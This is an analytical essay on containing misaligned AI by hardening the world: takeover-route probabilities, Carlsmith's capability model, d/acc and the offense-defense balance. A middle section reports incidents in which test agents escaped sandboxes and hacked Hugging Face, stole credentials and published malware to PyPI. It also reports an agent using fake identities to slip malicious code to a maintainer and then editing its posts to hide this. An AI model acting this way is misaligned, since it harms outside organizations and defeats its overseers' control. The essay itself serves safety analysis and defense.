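# Hardening the World Against Misaligned AI: Defensive Technology and the Limits of Containment

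## What does it mean to contain a misaligned AI by hardening the world around it?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. The harm it does depends partly on those goals and partly on what it is able to do. Most AI safety research deals with the goals, while hardening changes the world outside the AI, for example through more secure software or vaccines that arrive within weeks, so that an attack fails, requires more resources or does less damage. Containment by hardening succeeds when even an AI with thoroughly bad goals has no workable way to take control.

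An AI takeover means that one or more AIs permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, breaks the argument for takeover into a chain of claims, each conditional on the ones before. In one, some deployed AI systems seek power in unintended ways because of problems with their objectives, and do, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. In the next, some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Hardening can prevent the second step even if the first happens. A misaligned AI can therefore be "contained", meaning stopped short of takeover, and still do a trillion dollars of damage.

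The usual explanation of why an AI would seek power is instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals may all have reason to acquire them. Carlsmith thinks that people, including himself in earlier work, rely on this idea too loosely. To seek power for this reason, an AI also has to make plans, stick to them, and care about results far enough ahead for the power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to break into extra computers, however useful they would be. The AI also has to judge that going rogue (seeking power outside the control of those responsible for it) is better than its best option that doesn't involve going rogue.

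Carlsmith divides the work of keeping AI safe into "motivation control", which aims to make an AI not want to seize power, and "option control", which aims to make it unable to. He compares them to how societies limit crime, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult and unlikely to succeed. The two work together in everyday life, and he expects the same of AI. Hardening is option control applied to the whole world. To find out how much hardening can do on its own, one has to assume the worst about the AI's motives and ask what it could still achieve.

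### The capability frontier, the safety range and the sweet spot

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simple model for this that places AI systems on a single axis by how powerful they are. Each developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which covers systems up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The goal is to keep the frontier within the safety range.

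Three abilities determine whether AI development stays within the range of capabilities that can be handled safely. Safety progress extends that range, risk evaluation tracks both its limit and the capability frontier, and capability restraint holds the frontier back when the range has not caught up. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. The explorers carry a heat lamp that melts the slime (safety progress) and a weak flashlight (risk evaluation), and they can wait until the path is clear (capability restraint). Hardening the world counts as safety progress, as do work on an AI's motives and restrictions on its immediate surroundings.

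The next essay in the series, *AI for AI safety*, adds a range, which Carlsmith calls the sweet spot, to the same axis. AIs in this range are capable enough to radically improve safety work, if people can get them to do it, but disempowering humanity is not an option for them, given the restrictions people have placed on their options, which he calls countermeasures. A footnote specifies that the AIs have no option for disempowering humanity "that would succeed with non-trivial probability".

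Time spent in the sweet spot is unusually productive. A pause before it allows more human research, and a pause inside it also allows research by very capable AIs. A pause above it means getting that help from systems that could disempower everyone. If developers have a limited capacity for restraint, the sweet spot is therefore an attractive place to use it. Carlsmith is wary of his own argument, though, because developers who race ahead and promise to stop at the last moment are hard to believe, and because practicing restraint early might make later restraint easier.

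Carlsmith calls the range of capabilities above the sweet spot the "spicy zone". AIs in this zone have options for disempowering humanity, and people rely on them not to take those options. Developers might get little or no benefit from the sweet spot. AIs may gain the means to disempower humanity before they become much use for safety work, so that the sweet spot never exists, or capabilities may advance so fast that developers pass through it almost immediately. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith discloses that he works at Anthropic, an AI developer, and speaks only for himself.

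### The containment ceiling

Hardening moves the upper edge of the sweet spot, the containment ceiling. This is the highest capability at which a misaligned AI still has no route to takeover with a non-trivial chance of success, given the defenses in place. It differs from the safety range, which could extend well above the ceiling if a developer has good grounds to trust an AI's motives. Below the ceiling, an AI with bad motives can still do damage, but it is very unlikely to take over.

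A route here is one complete way to takeover, and it consists of steps that must all succeed. Its chance of success is therefore a product:

P(route) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | all earlier steps)

Suppose a route has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole route then works about 3% of the time. If a defense cuts one step's chance from 50% to 5%, the route works about 0.3% of the time, even though that step is still possible and the other four are unchanged. Whether 0.3% counts as trivial is a choice, and an uncomfortable one when the loss is permanent. Carlsmith notes only that the model works for any probability of failure chosen as the standard.

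Hardening raises the ceiling only when it closes the easiest open route or blocks a step that many routes share, such as getting computing power. Suppose that, with today's defenses, a cyberattack route opens at capability level 6 (the units are arbitrary), a biological route at level 7 and a persuasion route at level 12. The ceiling is then just under 6. If a huge effort on software pushes the cyberattack route up to level 15, the ceiling rises only to just under 7, because the biological route still opens there. Pushing the cyberattack route past level 7 doesn't raise the ceiling further until someone also hardens the biological route.

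The ceiling also depends on how many AIs act at once. Carlsmith distinguishes takeover by a single AI from takeover by several, which may coordinate or go rogue independently in the same period. He points out that somewhat weaker AIs will already have worked on security and monitoring by the time the first superintelligence (an AI vastly better than humans across the board) arrives. This is a reason to expect a higher ceiling against one AI acting alone. But if the AIs guarding against takeover might join the attack or stop working, the ceiling against all of them together could be much lower. Carlsmith expects the default path to superintelligence to reach a point where some combination of AIs could disempower humanity unless people actively and successfully restrict their options.

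John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to this framing in comments on Carlsmith's essay. He wrote that capability is obviously not one quantity, but he accepted the single axis as a fair simplification for a toy model. He had more serious objections to the safety range. The most powerful AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right, he argued, may be far more powerful than the one it could deploy safely with the coordination it can actually manage. Different actors also have different frontiers and safety ranges, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. He also felt that the essay was organized more around the worries people currently voice than around how future AIs will behave.

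Carlsmith replied that his earlier essay had named most of these complications, including multiple actors and dimensions, and that he had tried richer versions of the model but chosen the simple one. He conceded that he risked being too anchored on the existing debate. He argues, reasonably, that the model still applies when there are several kinds of capability, except that the aim is then to stay out of the unsafe regions of a space instead of staying under a line.

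For hardening, though, the extra dimensions matter because a single number for the ceiling can badly mislead planners about which defense is urgent. An AI could be far beyond human experts at breaking into computers but mediocre at biology. The presence of many actors, on the other hand, strengthens the case for hardening. One developer's careful safeguards do nothing about a careless competitor's AI, whereas secure software and good disease surveillance make attacks harder for any AI, whoever built it. Carlsmith lists how much the world has hardened itself among the collective factors that set each developer's safety range. If Wentworth is right that the least careful actor matters most, that supports spending on the defenses everyone shares.

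### Inside the laboratory and outside it

Option control starts with the AI's developer, which can monitor what the AI does, limit which systems it can reach, and guard the model's parameters so that nobody, including the AI, can copy them out. Carlsmith counts these local measures as alignment research and treats hardening the broader world as separate.

Laboratory security protects against one developer's AI only while that AI stays inside and the measures hold. It does not protect against a copy running elsewhere, or against an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Hardening still works in those cases, but it is slower and more diffuse because it depends on hospitals, banks and software maintainers who may never have thought about misaligned AI. It can also have side effects. Carlsmith mentions proposals for rival powers to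 restrain each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, in some versions through cyberattacks. Better cybersecurity everywhere would weaken that threat.

When people imagine containing a misaligned AI, they most readily think of a rogue AI that has escaped. It has little besides its skills. Because it must acquire, without drawing attention, computers to run on and money to pay for things, it runs into somebody's defenses at nearly every step.

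A misaligned AI that people trust is a different problem, because "capability" in Carlsmith's model covers the affordances people give an AI as well as its skills. A company may give such a system passwords, a budget and authority over staff or machines because it seems to work well. If the AI's employer has already granted it the first three steps in the earlier invented route of five steps at 50% each, two steps remain and its chance of success rises from 3% to 25%. If the defenders hardened one of those three steps, their work made no difference, because the AI did not have to get past it.

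The same defenses can therefore contain a more capable AI if it has escaped than if it holds a trusted position. Most of the measures that people call hardening are better suited to an escaped AI. Hardening against a trusted AI has to be more like the controls banks place on their own employees, such as separate approvals and limits on what any one account can do. A trusted AI may also be helping to build the defenses, which gives it the chance to sabotage them.

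### From differential technological development to d/acc

The idea of building defenses first predates the current worry about AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans are weak because, in a world of many independent powers, somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential. He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He therefore proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defense systems in place before many independent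 powers could get offensive ones.

*Existential Risks* also lists superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. Bostrom granted that it had dangers, but thought that the world would have to face them sooner or later, and that an early superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the arrival of defenses against them. Hardening the world against misaligned AI applies his principle to a technology that he had, with reservations, counted as helpful.

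Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the principle a political form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He proposed d/acc as an alternative to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, which calls for faster technological progress in every area. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He credits the differential part to effective altruist writing, but the political emphasis is his own and rests on his claim that free societies do best where defense is easy. His favorite example is Switzerland, which can leave power with its cantons because its mountains make it hard to invade. In the same way, he argues, a more secure internet reduces the need to violate people's privacy to catch individual hackers, and faster vaccines reduce the need for compulsion in a pandemic.

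His update, *d/acc* (2025), argues for combining defense, decentralization and acceleration by describing what happens when one is missing. Decentralized progress without a focus on defense leaves a world where attack is easy, which eventually leads either to a catastrophe or to someone posing as the protector and staying in power. Defense without decentralization relies on a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. Defense without acceleration gives up large benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead. The aim is therefore technology that keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". Containment has nearly the same aim, since it also cannot depend on an AI's good motives.

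Buterin's program is an imperfect fit for misaligned AI because it also covers Covid and authoritarian government, and much of it is meant to stop human attackers. Its defenses apply to misaligned AI only where the AI would have to attack through the same software or human bodies. Buterin counts settlements on other planets as a defense against disasters on Earth, but in *My techno-optimism* he doubts that even Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence. By 2025 he also accepted that speeding up defense might not be enough if superintelligence is only a few years away. *d/acc* therefore discusses legal liability, including liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a direct reason to secure it. If something stronger proved necessary, he would favor the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to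 99 percent for a year or two.

Buterin sorts defense into physical, biological, cyber and information defense. For misaligned AI, the list is roughly secure software and networks, protection against engineered disease, identity and payment checks that keep an AI from getting money or renting computers, limits on the machinery it could control, monitoring for rogue AIs at large, and tools that detect and block manipulation. Carlsmith adds ordinary competition, since well-behaved AIs working throughout the economy would leave a rogue one fewer easy ways to make money. He doubts, however, that this is where safety efforts do the most good.

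## What does a rogue AI need from the outside world, and has the outside world stopped one?

To take over, an escaped AI needs five things from other people: computers, money, access to their systems, human helpers (at least until machines can do the physical work), and a physical means of defeating people who resist, such as a pathogen or weapons. People outside the AI's developer could refuse to provide each of these.

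| What the AI needs | Who could refuse it |
|---|---|
| Computers to run on | Cloud companies, data center operators, owners of machines it might hijack |
| Money | Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges, customers |
| Access to others' systems | Software maintainers, network owners, security staff |
| Human helpers | The people it approaches, hiring platforms, police |
| Physical means | Companies that make DNA to order, robot makers, utilities, armed forces |

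Refusing to give an AI resources does little if it can steal them. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), otto.barten and Martin point out that an AI willing to break the law can run on hacked servers and hire people with money from hacked accounts. A cloud company's identity checks on customers do little to stop an AI that gets in through a flaw in the company's software. AIs working for the defense would have to obey the law, though they would also have lawful funds and the cooperation of the authorities.

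How much a rogue AI needs from the outside world depends on its plan. otto.barten and Martin describe a slow takeover, in which a trusted AI accumulates factories and robots before it strikes, and a "blitz", in which an AI attacks power, finance and communications soon after it escapes and uses the chaos to survive. The blitz needs far less money and machinery at the start, but it requires many systems run by other people to fail at about the same time.

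### Steps multiply, routes add up

Since the chances of a route's steps multiply, a route with four steps, each blocked half the time, works about 6% of the time. That sounds tolerable for a single route, but an AI may have several. If it has ten such routes, and success on one has no bearing on the others, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.0625)^10 ≈ 48%

Now suppose defenders get better and block every step 80% of the time. Each route then works 0.16% of the time, and all ten together give the AI a 1.6% chance. If the defenders forget one route and leave its steps at 50%, the total rises to about 7.6%, and the forgotten route accounts for roughly four fifths of it.

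These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The independence assumption also needs testing, because it is wrong in some ways that raise the answer and others that lower it.

An AI that is skilled enough to beat one defense is probably skilled enough to beat the next, so multiplying average success rates overstates how well the defenses work. Suppose defenders think they are equally likely to face a strong AI, which gets past any step 90% of the time, or a weak one, which does so 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is 50%, which would give a four-step route a 6% chance of working. The actual chance is 33%, because the strong AI usually gets all the way through. Across ten routes, the chance that at least one works is about the same under either calculation, 48% or 50%. But the outcome reflects the containment ceiling, because it depends almost entirely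 on which AI the defenders face. The strong one nearly always finds a route that works, and the weak one almost never does.

The 48% figure also applies only if the AI gets to try all ten routes. A failed attempt might alert people who then shut the AI down. If the AI tries one route at a time and each failure has an even chance of ending the campaign, its chance of success falls from 48% to about 12%. If every failure ends the campaign, it falls to 6%, the same as for a single route. Good detection can therefore remove most of the risk without making any step harder, provided that somebody acts on the alarm. The effect is weaker if many copies of the AI try different routes at once.

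### Can one weak domain sink the whole defense?

Security planners often use a "Swiss cheese" model, stacking imperfect layers of defense so that one layer covers the holes in another. otto.barten and Martin describe a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defense fails if an attacker can win in one domain, such as hacking or manipulation, and winning there is enough for takeover. In their example, an AI escapes from training, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again.

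Put that way, the theorem is close to true by definition, and the difficulty is deciding what counts as "sufficient". otto.barten and Martin say it's unclear how strong an AI would have to be in a single domain, though they think the ability to make an extraordinarily deadly bioweapon might be enough.

Vitalik Buterin took a different view in 2024, arguing that an attacker's advantage in one domain is not a failure in itself, because domains that favor defense can compensate. He noted that cannons made castles useless, yet it isn't clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. The example is odd given that nuclear weapons exist. It also doesn't explain how a strong defense in one domain would compensate for a weak one in another, since excellent software security can't cure people of an engineered disease.

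Buterin is right, however, when an attack has to pass through both a well-defended domain and a poorly defended one. An escaped AI that can design a pathogen still has to order materials, pay for them and get somebody to do the laboratory work, so payment checks and DNA order screening might stop an attack that medicine could not. If the AI already runs a well-stocked automated laboratory, it doesn't have to pass those checks, and the theorem applies. The dispute depends on how many attack routes stay inside one domain from start to finish, and there are probably more of them for a trusted AI than for an escaped one.

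### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, three organizations reported that AI agents (models that work through many steps using software tools) had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. The agents were trying to get the answers to test exercises, and nobody found evidence that any of them was trying to take over anything. They ran on computers the testers provided, so they didn't need to copy themselves elsewhere, an ability researchers test separately. The incidents therefore mainly test how well outsiders protect their systems, and they provide a little evidence about money and human helpers.

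The largest attack hit Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they got out through flaws in OpenAI's research infrastructure and went looking for solutions to their exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers. They also obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

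Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, through a monitoring system that uses AI to sort real warnings from noise. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints part of the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, the agents spent about two and a half days of that period inside Hugging Face and rebuilt their access each time defenders blocked a path. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and found no tampering with its public models and datasets. At that point, the company did not know whose agents they were.

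When the defenders asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, the providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The filters were meant to hold back attackers, but they slowed the defenders down, and Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The attacking agents ran without such safeguards.

OpenAI took much longer to understand what was happening. An internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an evaluation run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on July 7. The agents regained internet access the next day.

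OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, a day after a new alarm and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. By then, almost eight weeks had passed since unauthorized internet access was first noticed, and agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In the calculation above, a failed attempt helps the defenders because it can end the campaign. Here, the campaign continued even though people caught the agents more than once. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems, but only OpenAI could shut them down.

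METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published a 91-page analysis of the case. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. The account of the earlier missed warnings therefore rests on OpenAI's word, though it is easier to believe because it is unflattering to the company.

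The agents behaved very differently from an AI carefully planning a takeover. They were so active that they crashed the internal server on July 4, which is how OpenAI discovered that it had been compromised. Most of them already had the correct answer to their exercise, and the break-in did not improve their scores. An AI trying to stay hidden would have had good reason to do less, so a deliberate attempt would probably take longer to detect than these incidents did at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

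In another respect, the case exaggerates the danger. When OpenAI later reran such tests with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that such attacks would start less often in ordinary use, but it gives Hugging Face no extra protection against an AI that does attack.

### Anthropic's models in three organizations

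The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to review its own records of 141,006 test runs. It found six runs in which its Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. The company began its review on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day, so the earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations when it published, and neither had detected anything.

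The models needed no great skill. They got in through weak passwords and other elementary mistakes, which better security practice could have prevented.

Anthropic judged that the worst damage came from four runs of Claude Opus 4.7. The model took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Nothing on the company's side stopped it. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the target was real, but this never led it to stop.

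Another model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get Python code. To open an account there, it needed an email address, and for that it needed a phone number. It found no free phone service, and it tried several times to get money for a paid one but failed. This delayed the model until it found an email provider that didn't require a number. The delay is the clearest example in any of the incidents of an outside party's checks getting in an AI's way.

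PyPI's automatic security systems removed the package after about an hour, which was quick compared with the responses to the other incidents. But by then 15 real systems had run it, including a security company's malware scanner, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its network.

In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. This is encouraging about the model's motives, but the target's defenses had already failed, and an AI trying to take over would have carried on.

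Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been told they were in a simulation. That defense is fair for some of the runs, but much less so for Opus 4.7's. Whatever the model believed, the three organizations had to withstand the same attack. A month later, Anthropic was still analyzing what had happened, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

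### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In one exercise, it deliberately gave seven models internet access and ran them through a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

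In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who doubted the code opened it only in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

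The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. Once alerted, AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did, but this was about three days after the behavior began. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody was watching the agents as they worked.

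These cases are a poor basis for replacing the invented numbers in the arithmetic. Agents attacked real targets in 8% of AISI's runs but in only about 0.004% of the runs that Anthropic reviewed, and most of that gap probably reflects how the tests were set up. AISI's agents had open internet access, and some had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. All three accounts also include only the incidents that somebody found, so an agent that left no suspicious traces would be missing from them.

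AISI concedes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer who refuses bad code protects only one project, and an AI seeking takeover can try others. If one maintainer in a hundred would fall for the trick, an AI that approaches a hundred has a 63% chance of finding at least one, unless the first to see through it warns the rest. After this incident, AISI and GitHub, which hosted the project, removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had contacted.

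## Do advances in AI favor attack or defense?

Both sides used AI in the Hugging Face break-in, one to get in and the other to detect the intrusion. Better AI would have made both jobs easier, so it isn't obvious which side gains as AI improves. Scholars of war have studied the general question, which they call the offense-defense balance, for almost fifty years.

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If beating a $1 billion defense takes $3 billion of troops and equipment, the balance is 3:1 and favors the defender. For cyberattacks, later writers replace territory with whatever the attacker is after.

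Each ratio applies only to a particular attacker, target and aim. A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct illustrates this with invented countries. Seizing half of a mountainous neighbor might cost three times as much as defending it. But seizing the whole country might cost only as much as defending it if the neighbor has too few people to hold all its land. Against a third country with a long, exposed coast, the attacker might need to spend only half as much as the defender.

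The difficulty of a cyberattack depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. Shutting down a national power grid is much harder than copying a company's files, and takeover is far harder than either. A balance between attack and defense that leaves companies vulnerable to ransomware might therefore still be good enough to prevent takeover.

### Why growing effort can help attackers first and defenders later

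*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the ratio of attack to defense spending needed for a successful attack can change greatly as both sides spend more, though people often treat it as fixed. If $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defense, $6 million may be far more or far less than is needed to beat $2 million. For example, a country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little protection, because the attacker goes around. If both sides double their budgets, the wall covers the whole border and the attacker is worse off than before. The paper's historical example is France's Maginot Line. Partly because of the cost, France did not extend it along the Belgian border, and Germany invaded through the gap.

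Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them. In their model, a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender search for them with efforts A and D. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws, if the attacker and defender each put in one unit of effort, the attacker can expect to have 0.9 usable flaws. That figure rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls back to 0.9 at nine and to zero at ten, when the defender has found every flaw.

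### A system with ten flaws

One usable flaw may be all that an attacker needs, so the chance of having at least one matters more than the average number. Suppose each side finds any given flaw with probability q, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender doesn't, which has probability q(1 − q). The chance that this happens for at least one of ten flaws is

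1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (q) | Chance that the attacker holds at least one unfixed flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

When q, the share of flaws each side finds, is very low, the system is fairly safe because attackers have few flaws to exploit. Better tools make it less safe until each side finds half the flaws. Safety then improves, but it doesn't return to its level at 10% until both sides find 90%.

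Larger systems need even better tools for finding flaws. If a system has 1,000 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 99% of them, the attacker is almost certain to find one that the defender missed. Both would have to find 99.99% to bring that chance down to about 10%.

When the defender finds nearly every flaw, the attacker's skill hardly matters. If an attacker finds all ten flaws and the defender finds each with 99% probability, the attacker has about a 10% chance of having a usable flaw, compared with 9% if its tools were only as good as the defender's. This suggests that a thorough defender could hold out against a much more capable AI, but the result relies on several assumptions.

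The example assumes the two searches are independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, which could happen if they use similar AI tools. Suppose that at q = 50% the defender has found 80% of the flaws the attacker finds, instead of the 50% expected by chance. The attacker's chance of holding a usable flaw then falls from 94% to 65%. An AI far more capable than the defender's tools could have the opposite effect if it finds kinds of flaws those tools never detect.

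Instant repair is an even less realistic assumption. If a fifth of the defender's fixes are not yet installed when the attack comes, the 9% in the last row of the table becomes 90%. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models such delays. In its model, the expected number of successful exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the repair of flaws.

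The example also assumes that no new flaws appear. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study how this matters for attacks on AI systems, such as malicious prompts. They assume that repairs work, that later updates don't undo them, and that testers have at least a chance ε of finding each remaining attack in every round. Defenders then eventually close any finite list of N attacks, and the chance that one is still open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. If ε is 10%, 53 rounds are enough to be 95% sure of closing 10 attacks, and 123 rounds are enough for 10,000. If the list keeps growing, however, defenders may eventually close each attack and still always have at least one open.

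*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a system in which new flaws keep arriving. If AI quadruples the rates of new flaws, attacks and repairs, the typical number of open flaws doesn't change. Equal progress therefore never gives defenders the late advantage they get when no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this limit and expect automated tools to favor defenders decisively only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

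### Defenders who fall behind

Many defenders will not have tools as good as the attacker's. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only organizations that invest in defense. Suppose attackers' AI improves until it finds 50% of flaws instead of 10%, while a hospital's security team still finds only 10%. In the ten-flaw example, the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw rises from 61% to 99.7%.

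Whole countries could end up in the hospital's position. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a country's defenders may lose access to the most capable AI because of its price or because another government restricts exports, while the country's adversaries keep using such systems.

AI also changes which targets are worth attacking. Niche and custom-built systems have been partly protected because breaking into each one took a lot of manual work. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) warns that attackers can now use AI agents to target these systems efficiently. A rogue AI looking for computers to run on would not need to break into a well-defended bank if it could run on thousands of neglected machines.

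Defenders can still stop an attacker who has gotten in if they notice quickly. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who have to get through several layers of defense before anyone detects them. In that model, a small loss in the defenders' relative speed does as much harm as an exponential increase in the number of attacks. Defenders can improve their relative speed by slowing attackers down as well as by acting faster themselves. For example, they can require a person to approve risky actions, limit how fast data leaves the network, or lock accounts after failed logins.

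### Where defense may never catch up

Defenders gain the late advantage only if they can cover every point of attack by spending enough and covering a point makes it safe. Both conditions may hold in software but not in other domains.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense can cover every point. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits its target 80% of the time. On average, two missiles out of 10 get through, and 20 out of 100. As both sides add missiles and interceptors, the attacker keeps gaining unless the ship can surround itself with a wall of interceptors, and those would probably get in each other's way.

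A programmer who finds a software flaw can usually fix it, but a laboratory that identifies a new pathogen may have no treatment for it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one may not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a somewhat weaker model. If so, giving defenders the best AI would not be enough, and AI progress could prevent takeover through cyberattacks without preventing it through biological attacks.

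### Does the balance ever change much?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok looks at history instead of models. He points out that computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have not overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has also fallen sharply without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Between 1400 and 2013, the share of people killed in war varied a lot from year to year but had almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords to airstrikes.

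Tabarrok's tentative explanation for the balance between attack and defense is that attackers must also defend. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers need secure computers of their own. A technology that makes attack easier therefore creates problems for the people who use it. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has a heavy burden of proof.

Readers of his essay offered encryption as a counterexample. During the Second World War, teams of skilled codebreakers had a real chance of reading an enemy's messages. Today, anyone can download encryption software that probably no government can break directly, although a spy can still steal the password. This was a large shift toward defense, and online commerce depends on such encryption.

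Encryption also illustrates a weakness in Tabarrok's evidence. People put valuable things online only because they can mostly protect them. Without modern encryption, hackers might have stolen about the same share of a far smaller online economy, and the balance between attack and defense would have looked just as stable.

War deaths are also a poor measure of the offense-defense balance. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to Tabarrok, explains that strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. The reply also argues that a temporary advantage may be enough for an AI takeover. Many states have conquered or destroyed others, and the balance's later recovery did not help the losers. This objection is hard to answer because takeover is permanent by definition.

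The reply also challenges Tabarrok's explanation. An AI that no longer depended on human labor might not need air, food and a habitable planet as people do, so it could make the atmosphere unbreathable without having to defend itself against its own weapon. An AI that still needs human technicians to run its power stations would suffer from such an attack, so Tabarrok's explanation works better for an early rogue AI than for one with its own robots and factories.

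### When better defenses cause new problems

The Course Correct essay criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety comes mainly from speeding up defensive technology. It treats Buterin's d/acc program as the best-known form of defensive acceleration. Its main objection is that there is no single balance between attack and defense for technology to shift.

Two rivals have at least two balances, because either of them could attack. Suppose country A must spend three times as much as country B to attack it successfully, while B can attack A for a sixth of what A must spend on defense. Multiplying the two ratios gives

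3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

The result is below 1, so both countries do relatively better by attacking than by defending, even though B is hard to invade.

Now A fortifies its borders until an attack by B costs as much as A's defense. The combined ratio rises to 3:1, and both countries have reason to stay on the defensive. But a third country, C, has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon, which it has never used against A for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. A's new walls reduce that danger, so A's defense against invasion has made a biological attack less risky for C.

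Missile defense raises a similar concern in the real world. The Diplomat (2013) notes that a country could use an effective missile shield as cover while it attacks someone else. Even a general shift toward defense can do harm if it is only partial. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when offense has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars.

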